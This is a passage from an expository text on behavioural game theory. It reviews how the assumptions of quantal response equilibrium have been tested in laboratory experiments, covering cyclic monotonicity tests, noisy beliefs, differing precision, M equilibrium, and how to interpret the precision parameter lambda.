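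A more serious problem for both error rules is that errors came in runs. Someone who had just departed from the best response did so again about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent for everyone else. In exit surveys, some subjects said they had meant to signal unhappiness with the current convention. The standard calculations treat errors as independent, which makes 34 errors in a row extremely unlikely. But a few people who hold out for the convention they prefer can make many errors in a row. Each of Lim and Neary's 12 groups moved between the regions around different conventions at least five times in 200 rounds.

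Error rates may also depend on what other games people play. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that subjects coordinated more often when the payoffs of their games came from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half the variability in behaviour to noise in how people perceive payoffs. If that noise adapts to the range of payoffs people are used to, the same convention could be easier to leave in one population than in another, even if an error lowers a player's payoff by the same amount in both.

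## Tests of the assumptions behind quantal response

A good fit is little evidence for a theory that could have fitted any data, and a bad fit of the logit rule may be due to the formula rather than to quantal response itself. Economists have therefore looked for ways to test the assumptions behind quantal response equilibrium (QRE) separately. The most important assumptions are that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, that the noise in their choices doesn't change from game to game, and that they hold correct beliefs about each other.

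### Can quantal response fit anything?

Haile and colleagues showed that QRE with unrestricted noise can fit any data from a single game in which people choose every action at least occasionally. The proof starts from the data and finds noise that would produce them. In the Up/Down game where Row gets 9 at Up/Left, suppose Row plays Up 20 percent of the time and Column plays Left 60 percent of the time. Up then has an expected payoff of 5.4 for Row and Down only 0.4, so Row mostly picks the far worse action, which no regular QRE allows.

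But suppose Row misperceives only the value of Down. With probability 0.8 Row overrates it by 6, and with probability 0.2 Row underrates it by 24, so the errors average zero. When Row overrates Down, it seems worth 6.4, which is more than Up, so Row plays Down 80 percent of the time, as in the data. Similar noise makes Column play Left 60 percent of the time. Each player's expected payoffs here are based on the other's observed choices, so both players' beliefs are correct and the result is a QRE.

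Requiring the noise to have the same distribution for every action does not solve the problem if the noise terms can depend on each other. Suppose the noise for Up is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the noise for Down is always the next number, with 1 coming after 10. Both have the same distribution, yet the noise for Down is higher nine times out of ten. If one unit of noise is larger than the payoff gap, Row plays Down 90 percent of the time.

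Goeree and colleagues reply that neither construction is possible if the noise is independent and identically distributed, as nearly all applications and the standard models of individual choice assume. The regularity axioms also rule out both constructions.

These restrictions exclude most possible behaviour. A player with K actions can rank them from most to least frequent in K! ways, and each ranking covers an equal share of the possible choice probabilities. Given what the others do, only one ranking matches the order of expected payoffs, unless there are ties. Regular QRE therefore permits at most 1/K! of all possible combinations of the players' choice probabilities, which is a half with two actions, a sixth with three and a twenty-fourth with four. The other players' rankings must also match their payoffs, which usually reduces the share further, to a fifth in the Up/Down game.

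Logit with a single λ limits the predicted choice probabilities to a curve, but Haile and colleagues warn that even a curve can fit too many outcomes. In a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, logit players almost never choose one of the actions once λ passes a threshold. Depending on λ, they can split their choices between the other two in almost any proportion that favours the better one. If real players avoid the bad action for whatever reason, the researcher has only that split left to fit and can adjust λ to fit it.

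Comparisons between games are a more demanding test, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every game. Haile and colleagues call this assumption invariance. In 2007 they complained that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each version of a game, which rules out this test. In 2018 Goeree and colleagues described using one model for all versions as the norm.

### Tests without a noise formula

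Invariance, the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every game, lets researchers test quantal response without choosing logit or any other formula. Other distributions of additive noise, like the one that produces logit, make people behave as if they maximised expected payoff minus a cost of being precise. The cost function depends on the distribution, so under invariance it is the same in every game.

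Now take several games with the same actions and different payoffs, and imagine that a player used the choice probabilities from game 1 in game 2, those from game 2 in game 3, and so on, with those from the last game going to game 1. The total cost would not change, because the player would still use each set of probabilities once. If the total expected payoff rose, the player could have done better in at least one game. A quantal response must therefore satisfy

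Σ_m Σ_a p_m(a) u_m(a) ≥ Σ_m Σ_a p_m(a) u_{m+1}(a)

where p_m(a) is the probability of action a in game m and u_m(a) is its expected payoff. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. With only two actions, it just requires that an action becomes more likely when its payoff advantage grows.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the condition into a statistical test. They had 96 students play versions of a card-matching game with three actions (1, 2 and Joker). The four versions differed only in Row's payoffs. Students changed opponents every round, played in both roles, and played each version they faced 10 or 20 times.

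The pooled data rejected QRE, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a threshold of 30.0. All the violations came from choices made as Row. The first and fourth games illustrate the problem. They differed only in Row's payoff when both players chose 1, which was 10 in the first game and 20 in the fourth. The expected payoffs below are calculated from the pooled choices.

| Row's action | Expected payoff, first game | Expected payoff, fourth game | Chosen, first game | Chosen, fourth game |
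|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Row players switched to action 1, whose payoff had visibly gone up. But Column players also chose 1 more often in the fourth game, 49 percent of the time instead of 33, and the best reply to that is 2. Row players therefore moved away from the action that had improved most. Their choices violated cyclic monotonicity, because they would have earned slightly more over the two games if they had swapped their choice probabilities between the games.

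Differences in precision between people can't easily explain this rejection of QRE. If everyone plays all the games and faces the same expected payoffs, and each person's choice probabilities satisfy the condition, then the average of those probabilities satisfies it too. The experiment did not quite meet that requirement, since subjects played all four games in only one of the three sessions. Risk aversion doesn't explain the result either, because Melo and colleagues rejected QRE in the pooled data at every level of risk aversion they tried.

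Separate tests of each student rejected quantal response for only 29 of the 96 at the 5 percent level. This is weak support for the theory. A student made at most 20 choices in each game, divided between two roles, so the test could easily miss violations. It also checks only whether a student responds to payoffs, not whether the student's opponents do, so it isn't a test of equilibrium.

### Leaving preferences open as well

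*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) leaves both the noise and the value people place on money unspecified. In its matching pennies game, Row gets m₁ at Top/Left, 16 at Bottom/Right and 8 otherwise. Column gets m₂ at Bottom/Left, 16 at Top/Right and 8 otherwise. Both m₁ and m₂ ranged from 10 to 48. At the University of Vienna, 100 participants each played 200 games with changing payoffs, always in the same role, and received their payoff in euros from one randomly selected game.

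Varying both payoffs lets researchers separate noise from preferences. Changing only m₂ leaves Row's payoffs the same but changes how often Column plays Left, and therefore how attractive Top is to Row. Row's responses then show the shape of the noise. Repeating this at a different m₁ should show the same noise, whatever value Row places on the new payoff. If different groups of games imply different noise, people are not making quantal responses with fixed preferences and noise.

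The table compares this test with versions that assume more. For all participants together, a statistic above about 12.6 rejects QRE at the 5 percent level.

| Assumptions | Statistic, all participants | Individuals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value of money, logit noise | 246 | 70% |
| Unspecified value of money, logit noise | 182 | About 50% |
| Linear value of money, unspecified noise | 95 | About 50% |
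| Both unspecified | 94 | 30% |

So the usual assumptions account for more than half of the individual rejections. In simulations by Hoelzemann and colleagues, the most flexible test wrongly rejected true quantal responses in about 8 to 13 percent of cases when it had 200 choices per player, so some of the remaining 30 percent are probably false alarms. In the same simulations, when players disliked risk but the researcher assumed that they didn't, the test rejected QRE in at least 94 percent of samples of 2,000 games, although every sample came from a QRE.

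For the whole group, QRE fails statistical tests however few assumptions the researcher makes. But with 20,000 choices, even a small discrepancy is statistically significant, and QRE is still a good approximation. With unspecified noise, it achieved more than 90 percent of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random guessing, and it did about as well at predicting participants whose choices had not been used to fit it.

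Compared with logit noise of the same variance, the estimated noise had more small and very large errors and fewer moderate ones. A population that mostly makes small, payoff-sensitive errors but occasionally trembles would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of careful and careless people. Participants also behaved as if the action at the top of the screen were worth about €3 more than it was, whereas the usual models assume that the noise averages zero.

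### Noise in choices or in beliefs

The tests above are for noise in how people respond to their beliefs, but in a game the beliefs themselves may be noisy. Suppose Column plays Left 20 percent of the time in the Up/Down game. Row players always choose the best response to their own beliefs about Column, but those beliefs are scattered around 20 percent. Up is the best response to any belief above 10 percent, so most choose Up, and those with beliefs below 10 percent choose Down. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they sometimes failed to choose the action they believed was better.

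In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman (2022) developed this idea into noisy belief equilibrium. Players make exact best responses to beliefs drawn at random from a distribution. The median belief must be correct, and the distribution must shift up when the other player's choice probability rises. Errors still become less likely as the better action's expected payoff advantage grows, because a belief then has to be further from the truth to reverse the ranking of the actions.

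In the Up/Down game, this model permits the same combinations as regular QRE, but elsewhere the two models differ. Multiplying all payoffs by ten never changes behaviour in noisy belief equilibrium, because it doesn't change the best response to any belief. Noisy beliefs also can't make anyone choose an action that is worse whatever the others do. Second players in the trust game already knew what the first player had done, so noisy beliefs can't explain why some of them punished at a cost to themselves.

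In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (2019, revised 2024), Friedman and Ward repeatedly asked people for their beliefs to find out which kind of noise matters more. They used six versions of the Up/Down game. Row's payoff at Up/Left ranged from 1 to 80, and every other winning payoff was 20. The payoffs were percentage chances of winning $10, which should make attitudes to risk irrelevant.

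In the first stage, 110 students only chose actions. In the second, they stated how likely a randomly selected first-stage opponent was to have chosen a particular action, and then chose an action themselves. They did this five times for each game, with other games in between, and learned no results until the end, so new information could not change their beliefs.

People's stated beliefs about the same game changed anyway. The gap between a person's highest and lowest stated belief averaged 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players, and was still 21 and 18 after removing any steady trend. Careless reporting can't explain all of this variation, because changes in stated beliefs predicted what people did next. When a Column player's stated belief changed by one percentage point, the probability of choosing Left changed by 0.4 to 1 point. This held even when the belief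 was at least 30 points away from the one at which Column should be indifferent.

Friedman and Ward then compared two simplified accounts of each person's choices. One kept the noise in actions but replaced the person's five beliefs about a game with their median. The other kept the varying beliefs but assumed a best response to each. For Row players, both accounts were off from the observed choice frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points. For Column players, the average error was 13 points with noise only in actions and 16 with noise only in beliefs. Random guessing would have been off by 36 points for Row players and 41 for Column players. The two kinds of noise are therefore about equally important in these games.

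### Which assumptions held

Because Friedman and Ward had data on both beliefs and actions, they could test the two halves of QRE separately.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Given their beliefs, people choose the better action more often | Held |
| An action becomes more common when its expected payoff rises | Held |
| Beliefs move in the same direction as actual behaviour | Held |
| Beliefs are correct on average | Failed |

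The evidence is clearest for Column players, whose payoffs were the same in every version. For Row players, the result in the first row depends on how they value their payoffs. An earlier draft, Friedman and Ward (2020), reported that in every game there was a range of beliefs to which Row players usually gave the wrong response. The revised analysis allows the value players place on a percentage chance to rise less than proportionally with that chance, and it no longer counts this pattern as a failure. As in the Vienna experiment, an apparent failure to respond to payoffs may instead reflect an analyst's wrong assumption about what players want.

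The failure of the assumption that beliefs are correct is more damaging to QRE. According to the 2020 draft, Column players expected Row to choose Up overwhelmingly when the payoff at Up/Left was large, and Down overwhelmingly when it was small, but Row players stayed much closer to an even split. Row players' own beliefs were only slightly biased, towards an even split.

Friedman and Ward explain that Row's unusual payoff stands out. Column players assume that it will attract or repel Row, and reason no further. Row players have more reason to ask how Column will react to it. In a separate measure near the end of the experiment, Row players showed much more strategic sophistication than Column players. Roles were assigned at random, so the experience of playing Row must have caused the difference.

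Asking players for their beliefs can change how they play. Row players chose differently once they had to state a belief first, while a comparison group of 54 students, who never stated beliefs, showed no such change between the two stages. The beliefs Row players stated may therefore differ from those they held before they were asked.

### Differing precision and mistaken beliefs about it

People can also be wrong about others' choices because they misjudge how precise others are. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) starts from a model in which everyone uses the logit rule but λ differs between people. In one version, everyone knows the distribution of λ in the population. In the other, called truncated QRE, people can't imagine anyone whose λ exceeds some limit, which is lower for less precise people, but they know the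 relative numbers of everyone below it.

Truncated QRE becomes the cognitive hierarchy model if every player who responds to payoffs does so with perfect precision but still believes that all other players are lower types. Limited reasoning can therefore be described as an extreme case in which players differ in precision and underestimate others.

The two versions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a third of the players in the Up/Down game choose at random, a third have λ = 1, and a third always make the best response. If everyone knows this, Row plays Up 79 percent of the time and Column plays Left 29 percent of the time. If everyone imagines only people less precise than themselves, the figures are 83 and 33 percent. Rogers and colleagues ran experiments on games chosen to separate the models, but the models still had similar fits in most of the games. They found significant evidence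 that people differ in precision and, in some of the games, that people underestimate others.

### Replacing correct beliefs with correct rankings

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis went further with M equilibrium, which drops both the noise formula and the requirement that beliefs match behaviour. It still assumes that people choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Their beliefs may be wrong, as long as those beliefs lead to the same ranking of actions by expected payoff as correct beliefs would.

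In the Up/Down game, the theory allows Row to believe that Column plays Left any percentage of the time above 10, since Up is then the better choice, as it is in reality. Column can believe that Row plays Up any percentage of the time above 50. Different people can hold different beliefs within these ranges. The theory also allows for Column players who greatly exaggerate Row's preference for Up, like those in Friedman and Ward's experiment.

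A drawback of M equilibrium is that it predicts a region instead of a point. In this game, regular QRE permits the same region when the quantal response function is left unspecified. But if that function stays the same as Row's payoff at Up/Left rises, regular QRE also requires Row to play Up more often. M equilibrium treats each game separately, so it allows Row to play Up 90 percent of the time when the payoff is 4 and 60 percent when it is 9.

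Observed choices fell significantly outside even this region in one of Friedman and Ward's six games, where the payoff at Up/Left was 40. A model that combines noisy actions with noisy beliefs can account for those choices, but it also permits much more. When the payoff is 80, it allows 51 percent of all combinations, compared with 15 percent for either kind of noise alone. The combined model would be hard to prove wrong with data on choices alone. Data on beliefs make this much easier, because researchers can then test its assumptions about beliefs and actions separately.

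### What λ measures

If beliefs are noisy, an estimate of λ from choices alone mixes how well people respond to their beliefs with how much those beliefs vary. Friedman and Ward illustrate the problem with invented data. In a version of the Up/Down game, Up is worth 32 to Row on average and Down 12, yet Row chooses Up only 60 percent of the time. In another game, Row gets 32 for Up and 12 for Down whatever Column does, and chooses Up 95 percent of the time.

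The payoff difference is 20 in both games, but fitting the logit rule gives λ = 0.020 in the game that requires a belief and λ = 0.147 in the one that doesn't. Row may be equally careful in both. The lower estimate reflects uncertainty about Column, and it would predict far too many mistakes in the game that doesn't require a belief.

Differences between people can also distort the estimate of λ. Suppose half of a group have λ = 0.2 and the other half have λ = 2. When an error lowers the payoff by 1, the group makes it 28 percent of the time, which implies a single λ of 0.92. When an error lowers the payoff by 5, the group makes it 13 percent of the time, which implies a λ of only 0.37. The half with the higher λ make almost no errors this large, so nearly all of them come from the other half. The estimated λ therefore falls as the stakes rise, even though each person's λ stays the same.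 This may be part of the reason why λ had to be so much lower in the six-move centipede game than in the four-move one.

Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which the best-fitting noise changed with the size of the payoffs or with experience. A λ estimated from one experiment therefore describes how closely one group's choices followed expected payoffs, as the researcher measured them, in one game. To treat λ as a characteristic of the people, a researcher would have to show that it predicts what they do elsewhere. The price game is one of the more encouraging cases, because a λ from a different game predicted its average prices fairly closely.
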